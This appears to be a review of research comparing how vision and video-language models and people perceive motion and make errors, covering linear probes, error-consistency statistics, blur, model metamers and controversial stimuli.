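A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the model's activations at one stage, plus a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. The researcher fits the weights on some of the videos and measures accuracy on the others. Since the probe can only add weighted numbers, high accuracy means the information is present at that stage in an easily readable form.

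For example, suppose an encoder's output includes a ball's horizontal position in each of eight frames. A probe that weights the last position by +1 and the first by −1 gets a positive sum for rightward motion and a negative sum for leftward motion. It therefore recovers the direction even though no single number in the output represents it.

Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a model may never use what a probe can extract. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the researcher may, for instance, have probed the wrong layer. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two encoders that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through. At the same depth in V-JEPA 2,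 probes' accuracy at distinguishing physically possible videos from impossible ones jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95%, then declined toward the output. Probing only the last layer would therefore have understated what the encoder represents.

A probe's accuracy, like a threshold, applies only to the stimuli used to measure it. Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, also probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for the difference between possible and impossible events, but they used a newer, more complex and varied set of videos and found accuracy near chance. The same encoders did represent camera motion, with an AUC above 0.9.

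### Direction that a model holds but doesn't report

The best evidence for a reporting failure comes from *Which Way Did It Move?*, a study from May 2026. Its simplest videos show one geometric shape moving left, right, up or down at constant speed. The model receives eight frames, which are plenty for such a motion, and chooses among the four directions, listed in random order. The researchers probed the open model LLaVA-Video-7B at several stages:

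| Stage | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Probe on the projector | 96.5% |
| Probe on the image vectors inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Probe on the readout state | 95.3% |
| Model's answer | 27.6% |

The readout state is the vector from which the model produces the first word of its answer. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so the model barely used information that was available right up to the readout state.

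The answer format did not explain the model's low accuracy. It scored 27.8% when the options were words instead of letters, and 19.7% when it answered freely. Labeling the edges of the picture "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right" and telling the model to compare the object's first and last positions helped only a little, with the best combination reaching 34.7%.

LLaVA-Video's encoder, SigLIP, processes each frame separately, so its output represents where the object is in each frame but can't represent motion directly. The probe can detect motion by subtracting one position from another. The 95.3% from the readout state is more informative because that state is a single vector, so the language model has probably already combined the frames.

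The probe could also have inferred direction from the object's starting position, since an object that must travel some distance to the right without leaving the picture can't start at the right-hand edge. The researchers varied the start and end points and tested the probes on new paths, which makes this shortcut less useful but may not eliminate it. Training a probe on the first frame alone would measure how well starting position still predicts direction.

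The same gap appeared in all nine models that the researchers probed at the readout state:

| Model | Probe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 90.5% | 25.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 93.6% | 31.2% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 91.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.8% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 75.3% | 25.8% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 77.1% | 28.1% |
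| Qwen3-VL-4B | 97.8% | 66.6% |

These are small open models, and the newest, Qwen3-VL, had the smallest gap. The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on thousands of labeled examples of this task, while the models were not trained on it.

### Teaching the model to report direction

Training LLaVA-Video-7B on 100,000 questions about synthetic videos raised its accuracy on new videos of the simplest kind from 27.6% to 99.7%. The training adjusted the projector and the language model but not the encoder, which confirms that the encoder already supplied the information the model needed for these videos.

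The original training probably seldom required the model to recognize direction of motion. The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate that 0.91% of the questions in LLaVA-Video's training data depend on direction, but it flagged far too many. In a check on another data set, only 19.1% of the questions it flagged depended on direction, and it found 87.5% of those that did. With the same error rates, the true share in LLaVA-Video's training data would be about 0.2%.

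The improvement was smaller in more realistic scenes. The researchers replaced the shapes with objects cut out of photographs, used natural backgrounds, or did both. They also tried an additional training objective, DeltaDirect:

| Test videos | Original model | Trained on direction | With DeltaDirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, synthetic background | 27.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Cut-out objects, synthetic background | 23.4% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
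| Shapes, natural background | 26.9% | 75.3% | 86.1% |
| Cut-out objects, natural background | 25.8% | 61.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 25.9% | 79.3% | 85.9% |

On the hardest videos, the trained model's answers were 12.1 points less accurate than a probe on its readout state, so the probe must have scored about 73%, compared with almost 100% on the simplest videos. About 27 of the 39 points of lost accuracy therefore reflect direction information becoming harder to read before the final step, and only about 12 reflect a failure to turn readable information into correct answers.

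The researchers focused on those 12 points. For each direction of motion, they subtracted the average readout state for all videos from the average for that direction. Each direction's vector pointed the same way in every kind of scene but was only half as long in the hardest scenes, which suggests a weaker signal. Restoring the vectors' length raised accuracy by 15.5 points. However, lengthening the vector for the correct direction in each video gives the model information about the correct answer, so the gain is weak evidence about the cause of its errors.

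DeltaDirect aims to strengthen the signal earlier, at the projector. For each pair of neighboring frames, the software subtracts the first frame's projector output from the second's and averages the difference over the image. A linear layer then predicts the direction of motion as an arrow with two coordinates, such as (1, 0) for right and (−1, 0) for left. Training minimizes:

total loss = language loss + λ × average of |predicted arrow − true arrow|²

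The researchers set λ to 1 and discarded the extra layer after training, so the finished model runs exactly as before. Average accuracy rose from 25.9% to 85.9%. DeltaDirect contributed 6.6 points of that gain, and ordinary training on direction questions contributed the rest.

Some of the improvement carried over to real videos, where average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 58.6% with training on direction and to 64.5% with DeltaDirect. Guessing would give 39.7%. The benefit of DeltaDirect depends on the model. Across all the direction tests, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 0.8 points and lowered mPLUG-Owl3's by 1.4 points. Trained only on synthetic shapes and without DeltaDirect, mPLUG-Owl3 already reached 94.4% on real clips of objects pushed or pulled sideways.

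A model trained to report motion may report it too readily. After training with DeltaDirect, LLaVA-Video described a hand near a sandwich as "moving in a clockwise direction", although the video didn't clearly show this. One example can't show that the model's criterion shifted, but testing it on videos of stationary objects would measure its false-alarm rate.

### Does the encoding ever fail?

In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) looked for motion information in artificial networks and in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a brain region that supports object recognition. They recorded from 131 sites while two monkeys watched 300-millisecond natural videos. They trained decoders, small networks used like probes, to read an object's direction of motion from the neural responses or from a network's features. On natural videos, decoding was more accurate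 from networks built for video than from networks built for still images.

The researchers then tested the same decoders on appearance-free videos, in which random pixels follow the motion of the original object. The decoders could still read direction from the activity of the monkeys' neurons, but their accuracy fell to chance when they used activity from any type of network. This fits the multimodal models' scores of zero on SpookyBench.

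The result shows that IT cortex represents direction in a form that carries over from natural objects to moving noise, but the networks do not. The networks might still retain information about the moving noise in a different form, which the decoders would miss because they were trained only on natural videos.

A probe trained on one kind of video can miss motion information that is present in another. *Which Way Did It Move?* trained a probe on the projector's output for simple shapes, using the version of LLaVA-Video that had been trained on direction questions. The probe scored only 27.5% on cut-out objects with natural backgrounds, but the model itself answered 61% of the questions about them correctly, so the information must have passed through the projector. Training a new decoder on the appearance-free videos would test more directly whether the networks encode their motion.

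### Two encoders, one set of questions

In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) separated encoding failures from reporting failures more directly, by asking models with different encoders the same questions. Each video shows two copies of a clip, one above the other, and the model says whether the upper copy is faster, slower or the same. They tested speed ratios that hadn't appeared in training. Speed is a better test than direction here because a probe could read direction in their clips from the starting position alone.

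One encoder was SigLIP, which learned to match still images with captions. The other was V-JEPA 2.1, which processes the frames of a video together and learned by predicting missing parts of the video. The researchers connected each encoder to a language model with about 2 billion parameters and trained it on ordinary captions and questions, with or without counterfactual examples. Software makes these by reversing, mirroring or changing the speed of a clip, which changes the correct answer but not the scene, so a model can't answer reliably by recognizing what is in the picture. The counterfactual examples, when included, made up about 6% of the training examples.

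The table shows accuracy after 8,000 training steps, where guessing would give 33.3%:

| Encoder and training | Probe on the encoder | Probe on the last language layer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ordinary | 36.4% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| SigLIP, counterfactual | 36.3% | 35.8% | 34.8% |
| V-JEPA, ordinary | 86.7% | 46.9% | 33.7% |
| V-JEPA, counterfactual | 86.8% | 96.5% | 92.8% |

With SigLIP, the probe found almost no speed information. With V-JEPA and ordinary training, the encoder represented speed well, but most of that information never reached the readout state, where the language model produces its answer. Counterfactual training fixed this. LLaVA-Video's failure with direction was different because the information reached the readout state and the model still chose the wrong option.

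The SigLIP rows also show that a failed linear probe doesn't prove the information is absent. With counterfactual examples and about 27,000 training steps, the SigLIP model reached 55.7%, so the encoder's output must have contained some usable information about speed that the probe missed. The V-JEPA model reached 98.7%.

The improvement extends to other motion questions. On the speed questions in two existing benchmarks, counterfactual examples raised the V-JEPA model's accuracy by 38 points. On direction questions, the choice of encoder mattered more than the counterfactual examples. After 8,000 steps of ordinary training, V-JEPA was 19.7 points ahead of SigLIP, and counterfactual examples added only 3.7. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 53.5% on TOMATO, a benchmark of reasoning about changes over time, compared with at most 36.5% for other open models of its size. The comparison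 didn't include the leading closed models.

The type of training question matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced the counterfactual examples with a single question, whether a clip was running forward or backward, the model learned to answer it with 95.9% accuracy but didn't improve on the benchmarks overall. But in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, training on this question did improve broader temporal reasoning. Combined with a projector that preserves the order of frames, this training also produced a model that outperforms people on the test by Matta and colleagues, on which earlier models had scored far below people.

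V-JEPA-LM relies on changes between frames, because its average accuracy on six sets of new motion questions fell from 95.0% to 37.9% when the researchers repeated a single frame throughout each video. But the objects in those videos were visible in every frame, and none of the model's other tests used motion-defined stimuli either, so the results don't show whether it could find a shape hidden in moving noise.

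### Which cause fits which failure?

Missing frames are the most likely explanation when a model sees only occasional screenshots, as Zhang and colleagues' browser agents did, or when an event falls between two sampled frames. They can't explain most of the errors in *Moment-Video*, where the models usually had the evidence.

When models couldn't name the direction of a simple moving shape, the best explanation is that the encoder captured the direction but the language model failed to report it, since training that left the encoder unchanged almost eliminated the errors. Models fail to compare speeds for different reasons. SigLIP encodes little about speed in an easily readable form, while V-JEPA encodes it, but the language model reports it only after suitable training. In realistic scenes, encoding and reporting failures can both affect the same answer.

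An encoding failure is the most likely reason models miss shapes hidden in moving noise, but the evidence is indirect. The macaque study tested vision networks without a language model, and its decoders were trained on other videos. To confirm the cause in a multimodal model, researchers would need to train probes on the noise videos at each stage of the model, without dropping or shrinking any frames.

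A behavioral threshold can't show where a model loses motion information because it measures the whole system at once. Suppose a person can report the direction of a ball that moves 5 pixels, but a model needs 40. The software may be skipping frames, the encoder may represent small movements poorly, or the language model may respond only to a strong internal signal. More frames would help in the first case, a different encoder in the second, and more training on motion questions in the third.

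Changing one stage at a time can narrow down where motion information is lost. If the threshold falls when the model receives more frames, for example, sampling was at least part of the problem. A reporting failure is harder to test for from outside, because a better prompt may not reveal what the model has encoded. LLaVA-Video never scored above 34.7% with any prompt, although a probe could read the direction of motion from its readout state 95.3% of the time. If a company allows neither probing nor further training of its model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model failed to encode a motion or only failed to report it.

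## Do people and models fail on the same items?

Even when a person and a model are equally accurate, they may err on different images.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person is right about 90 of 100 images and a model is right about 80. They agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree often even when their errors are unrelated, simply because both are usually right. With unrelated errors, this pair would both be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so their expected agreement is 0.74. Error consistency, or kappa (κ), measures how far the observed agreement exceeds the expected agreement, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

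κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

If the two agree on 80 images, κ is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative κ means they overlap less than that.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced this use of kappa in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They named the measure after errors, even though it also counts shared correct answers, because people and networks are usually right, which makes the few errors the most informative trials.

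Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They consider a model that copies whether a person is right or wrong on some images and is right or wrong independently of the person on the rest. If the model and the person have the same accuracy, κ equals the share of images on which the model copies.

Because κ depends only on whether each answer is right, two observers who both misidentify a bear count as agreeing even if one says "dog" and the other says "truck". *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore also measures how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong.

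### Why a low κ is hard to interpret

In the example above, the person makes 10 errors and the model makes 20, so they can share at most 10. Even then, κ would be only 0.62. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give a general upper limit for two observers whose accuracies differ by d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)²/(1 + d²)

When two observers' accuracies differ by 10 percentage points, the upper limit on κ is 0.80, and they can reach it only if their accuracies lie on either side of 50%. The limit is much lower when one observer is nearly perfect. If a person is right 80% of the time and a model 99%, κ can't exceed 0.08, even if the person makes every error the model makes. If the model never errs, κ is 0 whatever the person does. κ can therefore fall as models improve, even if how they see doesn't change.

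κ is unstable when both observers are nearly perfect. If each makes two errors in 100 images, κ is −0.02 when they share neither error, 0.49 when they share one and 1 when they share both, so a single image can change the conclusion.

Klein and colleagues suggest making the task hard enough that people are right about half the time. Under their copying model, κ then equals the copied share whatever the vision model's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove its upper limit, since a vision model that is right 90% of the time could still reach only 0.2.

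A shared bias can raise κ. Two observers who both have observer B's hit and false-alarm rates from the signal detection example (98% and 50%) would have a κ of 0.30 even if their evidence were unrelated, because each would be right about nearly every image with a target and wrong about half of those without one. If one instead leaned just as strongly toward "no", κ would be −0.30.

Mixing easy and hard images raises κ too. Suppose two observers each correctly classify 95% of lightly distorted images and 15% of heavily distorted ones, and their errors are unrelated at each level. Then κ is 0 within each level but 0.65 over the whole set.

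Qian and colleagues compare the evidence behind observers' answers, so that bias and accuracy don't affect the comparison. Their measure, decision variable correlation, is the correlation between two observers' evidence across images. It stays the same if either observer moves the cut-off for answering. They used the scores of linear probes as the evidence, and trained the probes to tell two categories apart, such as cars and chairs, from either a network's features or the activity of neurons in two monkeys.

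The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately had lower correlations with the monkeys. On the same data, κ was 0.22 between the monkeys and averaged 0.13 between monkeys and networks. The gap between networks and brains therefore doesn't depend on using κ. But the study recorded about 100 neurons in each of only two monkeys, and it compared networks with neural activity, not human answers.

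### From texture bias to error consistency

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues altered photographs so that an object's shape suggested one category and its texture another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always named the shape, while the networks of the time mostly named the texture. Shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture, is 0.96 for people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that shape bias ignores accuracy, so a model could score highly by naming a few shapes and giving answers that match neither shape nor texture the rest of the time.

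In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare errors directly. They found that networks agreed with each other much more than people agreed with each other, but that networks and people hardly agreed. Qian and colleagues reanalyzed some of the data and found that both results were partly artifacts. Large differences in accuracy had limited κ between networks and people. The agreement among networks came largely from combining ImageNet's 1,000 narrow categories into 16 broad ones in a way that gave the networks shared preferences for certain answers.

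In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Models trained on larger and more varied data made errors more like people's, but people still agreed more with one another than with any model.

The reanalysis by Klein and colleagues supports that conclusion, but not many of the differences between models. To estimate the uncertainty in κ, they repeatedly resampled the original trials with replacement and recalculated it. Every model's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. The overall ranking was fairly stable, with about 94% of model pairs keeping their order in an average sample. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard that uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have been second.

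Klein and colleagues also found that with 400 trials, the interval for a single pair of observers is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, or at most 90%.

Texture bias has persisted since 2019, but its strength depends on how a model is trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders relied mainly on texture, while those trained with language guidance relied considerably more on shape.

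### Blurring the image makes a model more human-like

Training isn't the only influence on a model's errors. Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, had the most human-like errors of any model when researchers used it as a classifier, with a κ of 0.31 and a shape bias of 0.99. They suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They tested whether this alone could explain the result by blurring or shrinking the images given to an ordinary classifier, OpenCLIP, without retraining it:

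| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap in κ. It also raised κ for almost all the other models tested, although too much blur lowered it again. A filter optimized to maximize κ also removed mostly fine detail.

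The blurred model was as accurate as people, so part of the increase in κ could come from the closer match in accuracy. But the original difference of 6 percentage points would lower the maximum κ only to 0.84, a reduction too small to explain most of the increase. The difference may have been larger for some kinds of altered image, though, and the published κ is an average over all of them.

Wolff and colleagues propose that blur removes detail that people can't see in 200 milliseconds. The best blur closely matched the human contrast sensitivity function for that viewing time, and using the function as the filter gave a κ of 0.365. If they are right, much of the difference in errors between people and models came from the detail available to each rather than from how each interpreted the image. People who can look for longer see more detail, so the same blur might not make a model's errors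 more like theirs.

### New distortions

Models trained on web images have already seen many blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are rare online, each at five strengths. One replaces the tiles of a picture with other pictures of similar color, and another covers it with small patches from other photographs. Nineteen people viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The best person was right 55.2% of the time and the best model 67.5%. Only a few years earlier, people had clearly outperformed models on distorted images.

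The plotted values of κ between people and models range from about 0.15 to 0.45, although the main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. κ alone is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that models now outperform people by using different strategies. Only one person saw each image, so there is no κ between people for comparison. Some older networks were right only about 20% of the time, compared with an average of 47% for people, which limits their κ to about 0.44. Li and colleagues also compared each model with the full list of human answers, so some of the agreement probably arises because strong distortions are hard for everyone.

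The images covered in patches are better evidence that people and models use different strategies. At the highest strength, the patches hid about 92% of the object, yet some models still named it correctly, probably by using the background.

### Shape and grouping

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on closure and similarity, two principles of Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organize what they see into wholes. Closure is the tendency to complete a shape from partial information, and similarity is the tendency to group things that look alike.

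For closure, the models named the objects in 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 options. Ten people had already done this task for the 2019 texture study. A filled silhouette has a complete outline, so the task measures recognition from shape more than the filling in of gaps. The table shows some of the results. The κ for people is the average over all pairs of people, and each model's κ compares it with all ten:

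| | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only the four at the top of the table matched the human κ. Accuracy predicted κ poorly (rank correlation 0.38). For example, GPT-5.4 Pro and SigLIP had similar accuracy, but GPT-5.4 Pro's errors were more like people's.

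The four leading models are best described as matching people, not surpassing them, because κ between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 and the uncertainty around Claude Opus 4.6's score includes the human average. The difference of 0.26 between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is also not enough to conclude that newer Claude models see shapes less as people do. With only 80 images, the interval for one pair of observers would be more than 0.4 wide by the estimate of Klein and colleagues. Averaging over ten people narrows it, but the difference could still be partly chance.

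Models that resembled people in judging shape did not always resemble them in judging similarity. In one task, models saw three objects and picked the one least like the others. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest κ on silhouettes, made the most common human choice 40.4% of the time, barely above the 39% it would have scored by always picking the same position. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 56.2%. When researchers repeated the task with people, the most common choice stayed the same 86.3% of the time.

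A related task used three colored marks. GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with people on 76.7% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 30.8%, less than it would have by always picking one position. Neither task has a correct answer apart from what people choose, so these scores measure agreement with human choices. The study could calculate κ only for silhouettes, the one task with both correct labels and individual human answers.

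### Questions about ordinary pictures

HumanVQA, a data set by Kang and colleagues, is closer to how people use multimodal models. It contains 960 two-choice questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks. One hundred people answered them online under four viewing conditions, and 20 models also answered them. In the least restrictive condition, people read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked.

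In that condition, κ between one person and the majority of the others averaged 0.63. The highest κ between a model and the human majority in any condition was about 0.4. Several models were within a few points of human accuracy, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the whole gap. When people saw the picture for only 80 milliseconds, they agreed less with one another, and κ fell to between 0.37 and 0.39. A model with a κ of 0.4 could therefore look human-like or not, depending on which group of people it is compared with.

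Models of different designs made errors like those of different groups of people. Six of the models, including CLIP and SigLIP, process the picture and the text separately and choose the answer that best matches the picture. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who saw the picture only briefly, though for most of these models the overlap was about what their low accuracy would predict. The other 14 models pass the picture and the question together to a language model. The more accurate of these made errors more like those of people who viewed the picture at their own pace.

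Kang and colleagues tested whether this second resemblance arose only because some questions are harder for everyone. They shuffled each model's correct answers among questions of similar human difficulty, and nine of the 14 models still resembled unhurried viewers more than their shuffled versions did. The result is more reliable for the group than for any one model, since between four and 11 of the 14 were closest to people in the fullest condition, depending on the statistic.

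### What different errors mean for a person checking a model

When a model's errors differ from a person's, the person can correct more of them but has less idea where they will occur. The pair from the first example shows the trade-off. The person makes 10 errors in 100 images and the model makes 20, and only the overlap changes:

| κ | Model's 20 errors that the person gets right | Person's 10 errors that the model also makes |
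|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.23 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.62 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the person expects the model to fail on the ten images they get wrong themselves. If κ is 0.62, the model fails on all ten. If κ is 0, it fails on only two, the same rate as on the other images, so the person's errors don't help predict the model's.

The middle column counts the model errors that a person could correct. The person would correct them only if they formed their own view and trusted it over the model's. In HumanVQA, the six models that process pictures and text separately each missed roughly 340 to 410 questions, and the majority of people in the fullest condition were right on about 85% of those. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model, missed only about 62, and the majority were right on 28 of them. If its errors had been unrelated to people's errors, the majority would have been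 right on 50 or more. Its errors were therefore concentrated on questions that people also found hard.

Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that the human majority got wrong. Replacing Gemini's answer with the majority's whenever they differed would have corrected 28 errors and introduced at least 32. For the stronger models, about three-quarters of the questions that only the model got right came from three benchmarks that often involve small details in large images. People couldn't zoom in on the images. If they could, using the majority's answers might correct more errors than it introduced.

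Predicting a model's failures is even harder. On 518 of the questions, at least 85% of people in the fullest condition were right, yet on about half of these at least one of the 11 strongest multimodal models was wrong. Nine or more models were wrong on only two. Most failures on easy questions were therefore specific to one or a few models, and a person who finds a question easy has little way of knowing which model will miss it. People's answers also predict a model's answers poorly when the pictures are difficult. In *AtomEx* (2026), which used photographs that included look-alikes of the target, the answers of 30 participants matched a vision model's yes-or-no answers 60.4% of the time, against 50% by chance.

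Models also do poorly at predicting where people will fail. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to answer as a person would under each viewing condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. Human accuracy varied by 14 percentage points across the conditions, but no model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points, and the instruction did not bring the models' answers any closer to the human ones.

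A second model may not provide an independent check, because models can share errors. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every model it tested misclassified, when chance would produce about three at most. The chance estimate assumes all the images are equally hard, so the result may reflect ambiguous images as much as a flaw shared by the models.

A model's past errors are a more promising guide to its failures than a person's sense of which images are hard, because the errors tend to recur. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times each on 300 images in which they had to follow visual paths and report a sequence of colors. Agreement between runs of the same model ranged from κ = 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, even though many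 wrong sequences were possible.

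## Can separate measurements be combined into a map that predicts failures?

A threshold describes one observer and one kind of stimulus. A map would collect many thresholds, so that someone could look up whether a model is likely to fail under a given set of viewing conditions. Its axes would be stimulus dimensions, such as contrast and size. Each cell would represent one combination of levels and contain the model's threshold, the human threshold, their ratio and the uncertainty of that ratio.

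### A small map

The numbers in this example are invented. Observers report which way a field of dots drifts, and each threshold is the motion coherence at which they are right 75% of the time. The axes are contrast, dot size and frame rate.

| Contrast | Dot size (pixels) | Frames per second | Model | Person | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 30 | 24% | 12% | 2.0 | 1.6–2.5 |
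| 80% | 8 | 5 | 30% | 24% | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 |
| 80% | 2 | 30 | 48% | 12% | 4.0 | 3.2–5.0 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 | 60% | 24% | 2.5 | 2.0–3.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 30 | 30% | 15% | 2.0 | 1.6–2.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 5 | 38% | 30% | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 |
| 10% | 2 | 30 | none | 15% | above 6.7 | – |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | none | 30% | above 3.3 | – |

The intervals are based on an assumed standard error of 8% for every threshold. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is then √(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.113, so each interval runs from 0.80 to 1.25 times the ratio.

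With large dots at 5 frames per second, the ratio is close to 1, but mainly because the person does much worse than at 30, so a ratio near 1 doesn't mean that a model is reliable. The model's own threshold predicts its failures. The ratio shows where people would misjudge the model by assuming it sees what they see.

The last two rows show that combining separate measurements can miss a failure. Starting from the easiest cell, smaller dots double the model's threshold to 48%, and lower contrast raises it by a quarter to 30%. An experimenter who varied size and contrast only one at a time, and assumed the effects multiply, would predict a threshold of 60% for small, faint dots. In the map, the model doesn't reach 75% correct on those dots even when they all move together.

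### Too many cells to test

Ten levels on each of six dimensions make a million cells. At 1,600 answers per threshold, the model would have to give 1.6 billion answers. Even with short staircases of 30 trials and two seconds per trial, the human measurements would take one person more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

Experimenters can avoid most of this if thresholds follow a simple rule. Suppose the effects of the six dimensions multiply, so that their logarithms add:

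log(threshold) = b + s₁ + s₂ + … + s₆

Here b is the value for a baseline cell, and each s is the effect of moving one dimension away from its baseline level. Each of the six dimensions has nine such effects, so measuring 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 cells is enough. Allowing every pair of dimensions to interact, as size and contrast do in the invented map, adds 15 × 81 = 1,215 cells, for a total of 1,270. Adaptive methods such as QUEST+ and NEST can reduce the work further by choosing the most informative stimuli, but they can still miss an abrupt failure between the sampled levels.

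Human measurements made with one kind of stimulus can sometimes be reused for others. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) reports that four kinds of noise affected people similarly, as did five kinds of blur, so two sets of human data might replace nine. Models still need to be tested on each distortion, because two distortions that look alike to people may affect a network differently.

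### Searching without choosing axes

A map can only show departures along the dimensions that someone thought to include. Two other methods search the space of possible images directly.

**Model metamers** are stimuli that a model treats as the same although they differ physically. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

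1. Show the network a photograph and record its activations at one stage.
2. Start with an image of random noise and record its activations at the same stage.
3. Adjust the pixels of the noise image, without changing the network, until the two sets of activations nearly match.

Because later stages receive nearly the same input, the network also assigns both images to the same category. If the network discards only the differences that people ignore when naming objects, people should still recognize the object in the new image.

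People usually couldn't recognize images that had been matched to a network's response at a late stage. In the main test of five standard networks, 22 people chose among 16 categories, and their accuracy fell nearly to chance for the latest stages. Many of these images looked like noise. Four of the five networks had ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so a good score on that benchmark didn't rule out this kind of departure from human perception.

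Other networks often failed to recognize the same metamers that people did not recognize. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks do not. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion, because images that match several networks at once can be recognizable even when they are matched at late stages.

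The search method affects which departures are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that produced images much further from the original than metamers, at every depth. For standard networks, its late-stage images were also easier for other networks to recognize. Metamers therefore prove that a departure exists, but they don't show how often a camera would record an image that exposes it. *MAME* uses people's answers to guide its search through several dimensions.

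**Controversial stimuli** are images on which two observers clearly disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, scored an image by how confidently model A puts it in category a while model B puts it in category b:

score = the smaller of P_A(a) and P_B(b)

An image's score is the lower of two probabilities, the one model A gives to "7" and the one model B gives to "3". If these are 0.95 and 0.80, the score is 0.80. If B also classifies the digit as a 7 and gives "3" only 0.05, the score is 0.05. Software starts from noise and changes the image to raise the score. A person who then looks at the image can't agree with both models, so every human answer is evidence against at least one of them.

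Ordinary test images seldom show which model is closest to human perception, because accurate models mostly agree on them. In an experiment with nine digit-reading models, 30 people judged 720 "controversial" images, on which the models disagreed. The model that best predicted their answers had learned what each digit looks like, not only how to tell digits apart. No model fully explained the human answers. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) found that controversial pairs of faces could also identify the most humanlike of six networks, while randomly or systematically chosen pairs could not.

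Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied the method to four classifiers trained to resist adversarial alterations. They made 1,008 images on which two of the four disagreed, using an image generator so that the images contained object-like forms. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' categories. Each classifier matched individual human answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

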